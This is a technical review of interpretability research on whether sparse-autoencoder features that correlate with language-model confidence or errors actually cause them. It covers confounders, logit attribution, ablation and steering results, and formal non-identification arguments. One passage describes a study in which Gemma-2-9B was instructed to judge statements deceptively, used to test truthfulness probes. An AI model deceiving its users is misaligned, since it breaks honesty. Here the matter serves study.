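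The researchers averaged the activations of 24,576 SAE features at layer 8 over the last three tokens and compared failures with successes. After Holm correction, 146 features differed significantly. Feature 17,491 had the largest effect (Cohen's d = 2.93), with a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

An online catalogue of SAE features describes this feature as responding to cryptographic keys, and one of the eight objects in the texts was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 texts with that object and on 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same split as for the keys texts. Predicting failure from whether a text mentions the keys gives an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.839 for the feature's activation.

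Because the program chose the objects at random, there is good evidence that the word itself lowers accuracy. It may do so through the feature, or the feature may be just a by-product. Adjusting for the word would not distinguish these possibilities, because the feature and the word are almost perfectly correlated on these texts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every position. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy on the keys texts should have risen, but it went from 6.7 per cent to 4.4 per cent, a difference of one text. This counts against the simplest causal account, though several features together or an earlier layer could still be responsible.

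They also repeated the analysis with texts from five random seeds, including the original one. The failure rate on keys texts stayed between 75.0 and 93.3 per cent, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. I think this is less damaging than it sounds, because the three features that replaced it had d values of 2.78 to 2.90 in the original run and probably respond to the same word. Small differences between samples could easily change their order, so it would be a mistake to single out one of them as the failure feature.

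When the keys texts were removed, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Part of this drop is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained. But the largest d also fell, from 2.93 to about 1.40, which is harder to explain by sample size alone.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used task failure as their target and did not measure how certain GPT-2's output was, so the keys texts may have made the model either unsure or confidently wrong. Screening features against entropy can produce the same error whenever one word makes the model's output less certain.

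### Very large activations

Some confounders come from the activations themselves. Many transformers produce extremely large values, known as massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often including the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that these values can put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in middle layers along a single direction. SAEs trained from different random starting points tend to reconstruct that direction with different sets of features. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

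The evidence suggests that the dominant direction does not track confidence closely. Across eight models, it alone accounted for only 2 to 6 per cent of the variance in next-token entropy on held-out articles. The rest of the activation accounted for 60 to 78 per cent, although some of that gap is expected because the second regression used hundreds or thousands of coordinates instead of one. There is therefore less reason to expect these unstable features to crowd the top of a ranking by correlation with entropy, and the finding about them is mainly a warning about ranking features by ablation damage.

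Confidence measures that depend on the actual next token may be more exposed to confounding. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same direction accounted for 32 per cent of the variance in surprisal, the negative log-probability of the actual next token, but 2 per cent of the variance in entropy. This model's massive activations are concentrated at the first position, so the relation with surprisal may largely reflect position. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 per cent. Leaving it out is a simple precaution, but it made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B.

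### Screening for artifacts in Gemma 3

Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked for several confounders while searching for features. They used eight multiple-choice datasets and two sizes of Gemma 3, and presented each question in three prompt templates and four answer orders. The model answered with a letter alone, a letter followed by an explanation, or reasoning followed by a letter. They extracted activations from nearly 1.5 million prompt instances.

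Each feature was correlated with six output measures: the entropy over the answer letters, the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, and the probability and logit of each of those two answers. Only entropy measures confidence without also reflecting correctness.

Each feature also received four artifact scores.

| Score | Held fixed | A high score means that the activation |
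|---|---|---|
| Option letter | question and template | depends on which letter marks the correct answer |
| Prompt | question and answer order | depends on the template |
| Permutation | question and template | changes when the answers change places |
| Text | nothing | follows the subject, text length or wording |

For the first two scores, the researchers subtracted the feature's average within each group of prompts that shared the fixed elements, then calculated how much of the remaining variance the letter or template explained. They converted all four scores to percentiles among the features in the same setting and took the highest as the feature's artifact risk. A feature with a risk above 0.80 failed the screen.

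The cut-off is relative because it uses percentiles, so in every setting at least 20 per cent of features fail, even if all the artifacts are tiny. If the four scores were independent, 59 per cent would fail (1 − 0.8⁴). Some features would pass even if every feature depended heavily on the template.

The screen may also wrongly reject features that track confidence well. Reordering the answers can change a model's confidence, and such a feature would then change too, which could give it a high permutation score.

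The researchers found 81,304 candidate features without using the position of the correct answer's text. Of these, 2,205 passed the artifact screen and met the other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets. The researchers kept the best 300, which had an average artifact risk of 0.71, so passing the screen did not mean that a feature was free of artifacts.

### Late features and direct logit attribution

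A feature near the last layer can correlate strongly with low entropy because it raises the logit of one answer. For example, if a question has four options that would otherwise have equal logits, and a feature adds its activation to the logit of B, the entropy is 1.39, 0.92 and 0.26 nats at activations of 0, 2 and 4. The feature is not a general signal of confidence, since it might be inactive when the model is equally confident in C.

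With a logit margin, the overlap is a matter of arithmetic. The final residual-stream vector is a sum of contributions hⱼ, so apart from constant terms the margin between B and C is

z_B − z_C = Σⱼ hⱼ · (u_B − u_C) / s

Here u_B and u_C are the unembedding directions of the two letters, and s is the scale that the final normalisation divides by. If the terms vary independently and s is constant, the correlation between one term and the margin is the square root of that term's share of the margin's variance, so a term with 4 per cent of the variance has a correlation of 0.2. It would pass a permutation test and replicate in new data, because it follows from how the model computes its output.

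Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures this overlap. For a feature with activation a and direction d, the contribution to the margin is

DLA = a d · (u_B − u_C)

before division by s. If a is 3, d · u_B is 0.5 and d · u_C is −0.1, the feature adds 1.8 in favour of B.

The scale s depends on the whole residual stream, so treating it as fixed is an approximation, though it can be a good one. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions added up to within 0.04 of the true margin of 4.31 logits. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared a similar projection with an intervention on the direct path from a component to the output. The intervention accounts for normalisation, and the two methods gave largely similar results.

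A large DLA suggests that at least part of the correlation comes from overlap. To measure how much, researchers could subtract the feature's direct contribution from every answer's logit, recompute the confidence measure and see whether the correlation remains. This check is imperfect because a near-duplicate feature that writes in the same direction could preserve the correlation.

A feature can still have an effect despite the overlap. Removing a feature that writes to the logits should change the margin, unless later components compensate or other features cancel its contribution. In the example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, features related to verification contributed 3.5 logits at the last layer, but the layer's net contribution was only 0.7. The overlap does weaken the idea that the feature is a separate signal of certainty that the model uses to set its confidence.

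A small DLA doesn't rule out an effect either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary measures only its direct effect on the output, and that researchers need interventions to measure effects through later layers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that when a component works mainly through later ones, the projection captures a side effect and can produce an illusory interpretation. DLA with a fixed scale also misses any feature that alters confidence by changing s.

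Direct and total effects can differ a lot. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared them for 45 components of Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, on multiple-choice questions. The total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had significantly lower total effects.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a sharper contrast when it tested whether a model could detect a concept that researchers had steered into its activations. Its features came from transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Ablating the 200 features with the most positive DLA for the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. Ablating fewer than 200 features with negative DLA reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, even though those features directly lower the logit for "Yes".

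### Changing the screened features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues used DLA to shorten their list further. They kept features whose contributions consistently favoured either the correct answer or the strongest wrong one, along with some whose contributions were large but inconsistent. This left 55 features for the main experiments, 26 of which were still tagged for a possible artifact or semantic pattern.

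The researchers changed one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts per setting. They used zero ablation, mean ablation, and upward steering by one, two or four standard deviations. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen features that were active on the test prompts.

In edits to the question or the answer options, the selected features moved the margin by an average of 0.187 logits in either direction, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.014 to 0.067. After adjustment for the size of the edits and other differences, the difference shrank to 0.021 and its interval included zero, although a clear difference remained for the answer options alone. At the final prompt token, the selected features moved the margin less than the random ones did.

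Editing the selected features over the question and options changed few answers. Of 41,280 edits, 35 corrected a wrong answer and 36 made a right answer wrong. Among answers that were originally wrong, the correction rate was 0.189 per cent, compared with 0.058 per cent for random features, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. But each feature-prompt pair received five edits, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 pairs. Counted by pair, 0.17 per cent of the selected pairs and 0.14 per cent of the random pairs produced at least one correction, so most of the apparent advantage comes from repeated corrections in the same few pairs.

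An edit could also favour the correct answer under one template or answer order and work against it under another. The selected features were not detectably more consistent in direction than the random ones. Stronger steering produced steadily larger changes in only 51.8 per cent of the selected pairs. The published comparisons cover margins, answer changes and the probability of the correct answer, but not the edits' effect on entropy.

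The audit also tested *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a rival method for detecting false answers. *HalluSAE* used DLA to find features in Gemma-2-9B that favoured a wrong answer over the correct one, then trained a probe on the top 100. The probe separated false answers from factual ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on one dataset and 0.80 on another. The paper calls the features "mechanistically responsible" for errors, but its main experiments test detection and do not change the features.

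Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE to the final prompt token in Gemma 3. Its probes had a mean AUROC of 0.775, only slightly better than the 0.761 for probes trained on random active features. The HalluSAE probes gave nonzero weight to 711 features, of which 679 (95.5 per cent) failed the artifact screen in every setting where the method selected them. Only 59 per cent would fail if the four scores were independent. Part of the excess may come from how often these features are active, since rare features tend to correlate weakly with text length and similar variables, which probably helps them pass.

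Changing HalluSAE's features moved the margin by an average of 1.76 logits, compared with 0.154 for the selected features and 0.237 for the random ones at the same position. Large shifts are expected because HalluSAE chooses features that directly change the difference between the two answers' logits, but they did not correct detectably more errors. HalluSAE's features were active hundreds of times more often than the others, so this comparison cannot separate the selection method's effect on the margin from the effect of choosing frequently active features.

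## What a causal role is and why correlation does not establish it

A feature has a causal role in a model's confidence if changing the feature, with the input held fixed, changes the confidence. For an input x, a confidence measure C and a feature j with activation aⱼ, the effect of setting the activation to τ is

effect = C(x, with aⱼ set to τ) − C(x)

Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without an intervention, so they can calculate the effect for each prompt separately. Medical trials have to compare groups because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

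They also know which parts of the network can affect which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network and a distribution of inputs as a structural causal model, whose variables are the activations and whose arrows follow the order of computation. An arrow can run from a feature at layer 8 to the output distribution at the same token, but not back. But the arrows don't show the strength or sign of an effect.

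### Effects that differ between prompts

One feature can have opposite effects on confidence in different prompts. Suppose a model chooses between answers B and C, and switching a feature on adds 1 to the logit of B. If B's logit starts 2 above C's, entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.19 nats. If it starts 2 below, entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.58 nats. Over an equal mix of such prompts, the average effect is an increase of only 0.02 nats, which could be mistaken for no effect. Researchers who report an average effect should therefore also report how much it varies across prompts.

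Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that such variation is common. They removed each feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features pushed the logits in a consistent direction. The effects were especially scattered for features linked to operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, which makes sense because the word to copy changes. Entropy might change more consistently than the logits, since a copying feature could lower it in every prompt while raising the logit of a different word each time.

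### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A feature is necessary for a model's low confidence on an input if removing the feature makes the model more confident. It is sufficient if switching it on makes an otherwise confident model unsure. Ablation tests necessity, and upward steering tests sufficiency. Some features in the Pythia experiments with null controls passed one test and failed the other.

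An effect is mediated if it passes through a named intermediate. Suppose feature a responds to unfamiliar names and increases a later feature m, and both raise the entropy:

m = 2a

H = 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.3m

When a is 1, m is 2 and the entropy is 1.2 nats. Setting a to 0 lowers the entropy to 0.5, a total effect of −0.7. If researchers set a to 0 but hold m at 2, the entropy falls only to 1.1, so the direct effect is −0.1. If they leave a at 1 and set m to 0, its value when a is 0, the entropy falls to 0.6, so the mediated effect is −0.6. The direct and mediated effects add up to the total because both equations are linear, but they may not add up in a real network.

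If m were instead a common cause of a and the entropy, setting a to 0 would leave the entropy unchanged. An intervention can therefore distinguish two cases that partial correlation cannot.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe can predict confidence from a direction in a model's activations even if the later layers don't use that direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested for this with a probe for truthfulness instead of confidence. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". They then ranked 16,384 SAE features, first by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and then by how sensitive the difference between the two answers' logits was to the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, compared with two or three expected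 by chance.

In five repetitions, ablating 23 features that ranked high on both lists reversed 10.5 per cent of the answers on average. Ablating 23 that ranked high only for the probe reversed 5.9 per cent, and ablating random features reversed 1.0 per cent. In the main comparison, the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared features did.

The researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the output, which partly explains the difference between 10.5 and 5.9 per cent. The random features are also a weak baseline, since most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Probe-only features reversed 5.9 per cent of answers, so Tiwari and colleagues go too far when they write that these features affect the probe without changing behaviour. Their results support the narrower claim that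 a feature's alignment with a successful probe is a poor guide to how much the output depends on that feature.

### Two models with the same correlations

The general argument against inferring an effect from a correlation has three premises:

1. A correlation depends only on the activations and outputs that natural inputs produce.
2. An intervention usually creates an activation that no natural input produces.
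3. Two models can give the same outputs for all natural activations and different outputs for the altered one.

Two such models would show identical correlations and different effects, so the correlation cannot determine the effect.

Suppose two features are always equal on natural inputs, either both 0 or both 1, and the entropy is 0 nats when they are 0 and 1 nat when they are 1. Each feature has a correlation of 1 with entropy. At least five rules for computing the entropy fit these observations, but they predict different entropies when researchers change the features.

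| Entropy equals | Both features at 1 | First changed from 1 to 0 | Both changed from 1 to 0 | First changed from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the second feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| their average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the first feature is changed, the second keeps its natural value. If the entropy equals the larger activation, each feature is sufficient for high entropy but neither is necessary. If it equals the smaller one, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. A larger sample, a stricter significance threshold or a replication on new inputs would not distinguish these rules, because the two features would still be equal. Inputs where they differed could rule out some of the possibilities, but near-duplicate features may differ too rarely for this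 to help.

Ablation can also mislead under the rule with the larger activation, because removing either feature alone does nothing, while removing both eliminates the uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causal pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, and considers it widespread in neural networks. If ablating one feature has no effect, that feature is not necessary, but it may still have a causal role alongside a substitute.

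### The non-identification result

Guo and colleagues turned this argument into a proposition in October 2026. Their target is the first-order effect of an intervention, which they call its attribution:

α = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

The edit is the change the intervention makes to the residual stream. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the residual stream, so their product estimates the edit's effect as if the output changed linearly.

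The proposition is easiest to see with two prompts and a residual stream of two numbers. Suppose the prompts give (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the outputs are −1.0 and −0.4. Every function of the form

F = −1.0 + 0.6x₁ + t x₂

fits both prompts perfectly, whatever the value of t, because x₂ is zero on both. Steering x₂ up by 1 changes the output by t, which could be 5, −5 or 0. More generally, if an edit has any component outside the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, the observations are compatible with every possible attribution, positive or negative. This covers correlations, rank tests, group differences, probe weights and any other statistic computed from the same activations and outputs.

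The proof assumes that terms like t x₂ could be part of the model. If someone can rule them out, for example by inspecting the weights, the conclusion no longer follows. The proposition also applies only to edits that leave the observed space. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, typically more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside that space. This is unsurprising because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions. With far more prompts, the observed differences could in principle fill the whole space.

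### Three reasons why a probe gets the effect wrong

Even then, a probe's prediction can be wrong. If the output rises by 0.3 per unit of activation across prompts, it is natural to predict that steering the feature up by one unit will raise the output by 0.3. Guo and colleagues proved that the gap between such a prediction and the attribution always splits exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

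They give a small example of each, and the last column of the table adds the average effect of carrying out the whole edit.

| Term | Example | Probe | Gradient | Whole edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1, output is x³, add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x₁ always equals x₂, output is x₂, add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2, output is x²/4, set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

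The Stein residual arises when the output's response to the activations is curved. In the example, the straight line that the probe fits between the prompts has a slope of 1, while the curve has a slope of 3 at both observed points. The residual is zero if the response is a straight line, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

The omitted-variable term arises because natural inputs change several things together, while the intervention changes only some of them. In the case of equal features, this term is the whole error. It also arises when an ablation changes a feature at earlier token positions but the probe reads only the last position.

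The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation, where the size of the edit depends on the prompt. In the example, the output is more sensitive to the activation on the prompt where the activation is larger, so multiplying the average edit by the average slope leaves out the covariance. Steering by a fixed amount avoids this problem because the edit is the same on every prompt.

In the last row of the table, the probe happens to predict the effect of the full ablation exactly, and the gradient predicts twice the true effect. Attribution describes small changes well by definition, but testing whether it also predicts the effect of a full ablation requires an experiment.

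### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues ran those experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the reference answer, which measures the model's confidence in that answer. This is the same as the model's confidence in its own answer only when it answers correctly.

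For features selected by an observational importance method, the effect attributed to steering was typically 3 to 5 per cent of what the probe predicted, so the probe overstated the effect by a factor of 20 to 35. Sampling noise alone would have produced a much smaller gap. There is weaker evidence that probes get the direction of the effect wrong. The steering effect and the probe's prediction had opposite signs in 27 of the 141 feature-task pairs where both differed significantly from zero.

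One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that the importance method ranked first raised this to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a favourable contrast, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

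The ablation results cover many more cases. When an ablation changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below the 50 per cent expected by chance mainly because the comparison counts a prediction of no change as a miss. The probe reads only the final token position, so it predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there.

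Other figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The correlation between predicted and actual changes, averaged over tasks, ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 for the gradient and from −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe. Probes that averaged over all prompt positions almost never missed a feature altogether, but their predictions still had the opposite sign from the attribution in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

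### A neuron that works like a thermostat

One variable can also have a strong effect on another while barely correlating with it. A thermostat turns the heating up when the weather is cold and down when it is warm. If the thermostat works well, the room temperature hardly changes, so it has almost no correlation with the heating, even though the heating controls it.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller of this type. The controller's output directly affected the quantity it was controlling, but the correlation between them was 0.002. The output's correlation with the outside disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance could reach the controller only through the controlled quantity. Many methods for inferring causes from observational data rely on faithfulness, the assumption that a causal link leaves a correlation. Kennaway argues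 that control systems routinely violate this assumption because their purpose is to cancel outside influences.

A neuron that stabilised a model's entropy could produce the same pattern. Let E be the entropy that the output would have without the neuron. Suppose the neuron is more active when E is low, with activation n = 2 − E, and each unit of activation adds b to the entropy. The final entropy is then

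E + bn = (1 − b)E + 2b = 2 − (1 − b)n

| b | Final entropy | Correlation between n and final entropy | Effect of raising n by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − n | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 − 0.5n | −1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | none, because entropy is constant | +1 |
| 1.5 | 2 + 0.5n | +1 | +1.5 |

With b = 1, the neuron cancels all variation in entropy, so its activation cannot correlate with entropy. With b = 0.5, it cancels half the variation, and its activation has a perfect negative correlation with entropy even though raising the activation raises entropy. A neuron with no effect on entropy would show the same correlation.

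The thermostat keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it, but the neuron acts only once in a pass through the network and cannot respond to its own effect. Perfect cancellation therefore requires b to be exactly 1. The reversed sign requires only that b be between 0 and 1. Both effects could occur in practice, because language models contain neurons that appear to regulate entropy.

Measuring E would not solve the problem in this example, because n is an exact function of E. If the neuron also varied for other reasons, a regression of final entropy on both E and n could recover b. But the researcher would have to know that E mattered and measure it accurately.

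### Gradients as a substitute for experiments

One objection is that this caution comes from fields where the mechanism is hidden. Researchers who have a language model's weights can inspect its internals, and one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation.

Guo and colleagues agree, and recommend that. Their proposition limits only what researchers can learn from correlations. A gradient is a different kind of evidence, because it is the effect of a very small intervention, calculated without carrying the intervention out. The objection is therefore a good reason to compute gradients, but it doesn't support inferring effects from correlations.

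Gradients become less reliable as the intervention grows. When the researchers steered each feature by its highest observed activation, the response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted value for 4 to 24 per cent of the pairs selected by the importance method. When they steered by five times that amount, the share rose to 65 to 74 per cent. Like single ablations, gradients can also miss a feature that has a substitute.

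### Features chosen by correlation that do steer

Another objection is that choosing features to steer with by correlation seems to work. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) correlated SAE features with whether a model's answer was correct, took the most positively correlated feature in each layer and added those features' directions to the residual stream. This raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 47 to 74 per cent.

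The results show that correlation can find useful candidate features, but not that features correlated with confidence can control it, because the target was correctness. Many top-ranked features failed when tested individually. One version of the method kept only the features that improved results on validation data. With Llama-3.1-8B, it kept 24 of 31 features on MMLU but only 5 of 31 on the harder MMLU-Pro.

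Subtracting features correlated with wrong answers did not help either. Subtracting the most strongly correlated one left accuracy on MMLU unchanged, and subtracting one from each layer lowered it to 49.5 per cent. If correlation reliably indicated an effect, subtracting these features should have helped about as much as adding features correlated with correct answers.

It is also unclear how much of the MMLU gain reflects better answers. In one run, steering raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.3 per cent, but forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four letters gave 55.4 per cent. Most of the improvement could therefore come from answering in the right format. However, steering without the features described as related to formatting kept 89 per cent of the average gain, though features whose descriptions don't mention formatting may also affect it.

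The control with random features gave an accuracy of 6.3 per cent, which Cho and colleagues compare to chance. Chance is 25 per cent with four options, so the random features evidently damaged the output. The control therefore shows only that the correlated features were less harmful than random ones at the strengths used. A fairer control would leave the model able to answer.

*CorrSteer* uses correlation to choose candidate features and intervention to test whether they have a causal effect. Its successes came from features that researchers had already changed and measured, which fits the argument from the three premises.

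### When prediction is enough

A system that abstains when the model is unsure needs a signal that predicts uncertainty, but the signal does not have to cause anything. The "keys" feature in GPT-2 predicted failures well, although removing it did not prevent them. The regulating neuron with b = 0.5 would be an even better warning signal, since its activation predicts the final entropy exactly. However, someone who increased that neuron's activation to make the model more confident would make it less confident.

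Prediction also requires the relation to hold on the inputs that the system will encounter. Stacey and colleagues tested probes of answer quality, which lost more than half of their performance on a new dataset. Finding a causal role does not guarantee that the relation will hold, because a feature's effect can vary with context. For a warning system, tests on new kinds of input are probably more useful than ablations.

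### Choosing features by their effect

Researchers who want to change a model can rank features by effect from the start. Guo and colleagues compared sets of up to ten features selected by attribution with sets selected by correlation. On held-out prompts, ablating the attribution sets had a larger average effect on the answer's log-probability in all 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution's advantage over the observational importance method was less certain. It had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

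Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, ranked features by how much amplifying them shifts what they call token confidence. For the k most probable next tokens, it is

C_k = −(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ

They computed C_k once in an ordinary run and once with the feature amplified, and selected the features whose C_k changed most in either direction. They then used these features to steer three models towards particular concepts. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency.

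| Model | All features | Selected by an earlier output-based score | Selected by change in token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

These averages are 13 to 41 per cent higher than the earlier score. The abstract gives an average gain of 52.52 per cent, perhaps because that figure averages the percentage gains for individual SAEs. The scores may also be somewhat too high because each SAE's score comes from the best of several feature subsets.

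The name "token confidence" is misleading when k is more than 1. Wang and colleagues interpret a lower C_k as higher confidence, which is correct for k = 1. But with k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, so the more confident distribution has the higher value. C_k therefore can't show whether a feature makes the model more or less confident, though this does not undermine the selection, which ignores the sign. Entropy or top probability would be better for showing the direction of the effect.

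Ranking features by effect measures causal influence directly, but only for the change that the researchers make. Strong amplification may push a feature's activation far beyond its usual range. A feature that has a large effect when amplified this much may still explain little of why a model is more confident on one ordinary question than on another, if its activation is nearly the same on both.

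## Features that track confidence or error but do little when changed

Two studies from spring 2026 identified signals of error or uncertainty inside language models and found that changing them hardly changed the output. Both studies also changed other signals, with much larger effects. This makes the null results more informative, because it shows that the methods can alter the output at least sometimes. A null result may mean that the signal has no causal role, but it can also have other causes.

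### Sorting features by uncertainty and error

Patel and colleagues split the 14,042 test questions of MMLU into a discovery half and a validation half. On the discovery half, they sorted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B by correctness and by entropy, keeping only the most and least certain quarters. They ran two Mann-Whitney tests on each feature's activation at the final prompt token.

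The test for uncertainty compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers, so correctness was the same in both groups. The test for error compared confident wrong answers with confident right answers. A feature passed a test if p was below 0.05 and its mean activation was higher for the uncertain or wrong answers. Neither test included answers that were both uncertain and wrong.

| Tests passed | Features in Llama | Features in Gemma |
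|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both (mixed features) | 102 | 934 |

The paper calls the mixed features "confounded", which invites confusion with confounders.

### Effects of ablation

The researchers zero-ablated features one at a time on the discovery questions, at the final token only. They chose the features with the largest effect sizes, up to five per layer from each category.

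Ablating the error features had very little effect on accuracy or entropy. For 68 per cent of the 137 features tested in Llama, ablation barely changed accuracy. The average change was −0.03 percentage points in accuracy and +0.001 nats in entropy. In Gemma, the averages over 195 features were −0.01 points and +0.0003 nats.

Some uncertainty features had large effects. The most damaging feature in each model lowered accuracy by 10.21 points in Llama and 8.70 points in Gemma. The Llama feature was at the last layer, so it may have favoured particular answers directly instead of signalling general uncertainty.

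The main result for mixed features comes from ablating many of them together. The researchers first kept only the features whose individual ablation lowered average entropy without lowering accuracy, then ablated these together on the validation questions. As a control, they screened random active features the same way and ablated the same number in each layer.

| Features ablated together | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
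|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed (55 in Llama, 39 in Gemma) | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The mixed features do seem to affect confidence, but they affect correctness much less. Screening for lower entropy makes a drop in entropy likely, but the random features passed the same screening and barely changed entropy. If the other three options share the remaining probability equally, the drop in entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 corresponds to a rise in top probability from about 0.76 to about 0.96. Llama was still right only 63 per cent of the time, so the ablation made it badly overconfident.

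Lower entropy can also come with worse answers. When the researchers screened for lower entropy alone, 86 features passed. Ablating them reduced entropy by about as much as before but lowered accuracy by 10.78 points.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Error features were ablated one at a time, while 55 mixed features were ablated together, so part of the contrast between the two groups reflects the number of features ablated. If the average effects of Llama's 137 error features added up, ablating all of them would lower accuracy by about 4 points and raise entropy by about 0.14 nats. The effects may not add up, and the paper doesn't report a joint ablation of the error features that would test this.

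It is also unclear how many of the error features really track errors, because the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. About 2.5 per cent of unrelated features would pass each test by chance, or about 26,000 of Llama's million or so. Only 357 passed the test for error, presumably because most features are almost never active at the final token. But if even 14,000 features were active often enough to test, chance could account for all 357. The features the researchers ablated are less likely to be false positives than the rest, because they had the largest effect sizes in their layers.

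The labels are also unstable. When the researchers split the answers at the median entropy instead, only 7.5 per cent of Llama's error features kept their label, compared with 90.2 per cent of the mixed features. Most of the error features that lost their label became mixed, because they now also passed the test for uncertainty. Patel and colleagues reply that the original, stricter split isolates the purest error features, so the lack of effect from changing them is still informative. However, a feature is labelled "error only" partly because it fails the test for uncertainty. Since that test leaves out half the answers, failing it is weak evidence that the feature is unrelated to uncertainty.

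I find it more damaging that classifiers trained to predict correctness from the activations of the paper's error features did little better than chance on the validation questions. Three mixed features from layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for output entropy. Tests on features that barely predict errors on new questions cannot show much about whether error-tracking features matter. The ablated "keys" feature in GPT-2 is a clearer example of prediction without an effect.

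### The model's representation of its own entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, grouped activation vectors from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into bins by the entropy of the next-token distribution and averaged the vectors in each bin. The averages formed a curve ordered from low entropy to high, so the model's activations contain easily readable information about that entropy.

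To test whether the model uses this information, they steered towards each of 20 bins at layers 4 to 20, in eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. Each edit was 1.5 times the difference between the bin's average and the overall average. The bins spanned 0.93 nats, but output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in the chat contexts and 0.06 on the web text. The fitted slopes were 0.011 and 0.035, where a slope of 1 would mean that output entropy changed as much as the target did.

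Steering along a representation of surprise worked much better. Surprise is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token it has just read. G. and Lindsey steered towards each surprise bin at layers 0 to 39, using half the bin's difference from the overall average. They used ten contexts at each of several levels of starting entropy. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. Over a comparable range of bins, the change in entropy was roughly as large as the range itself.

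A separate experiment changed the input instead of the activations. The researchers appended tokens of varying probability to a fixed context and found an approximately linear relation:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

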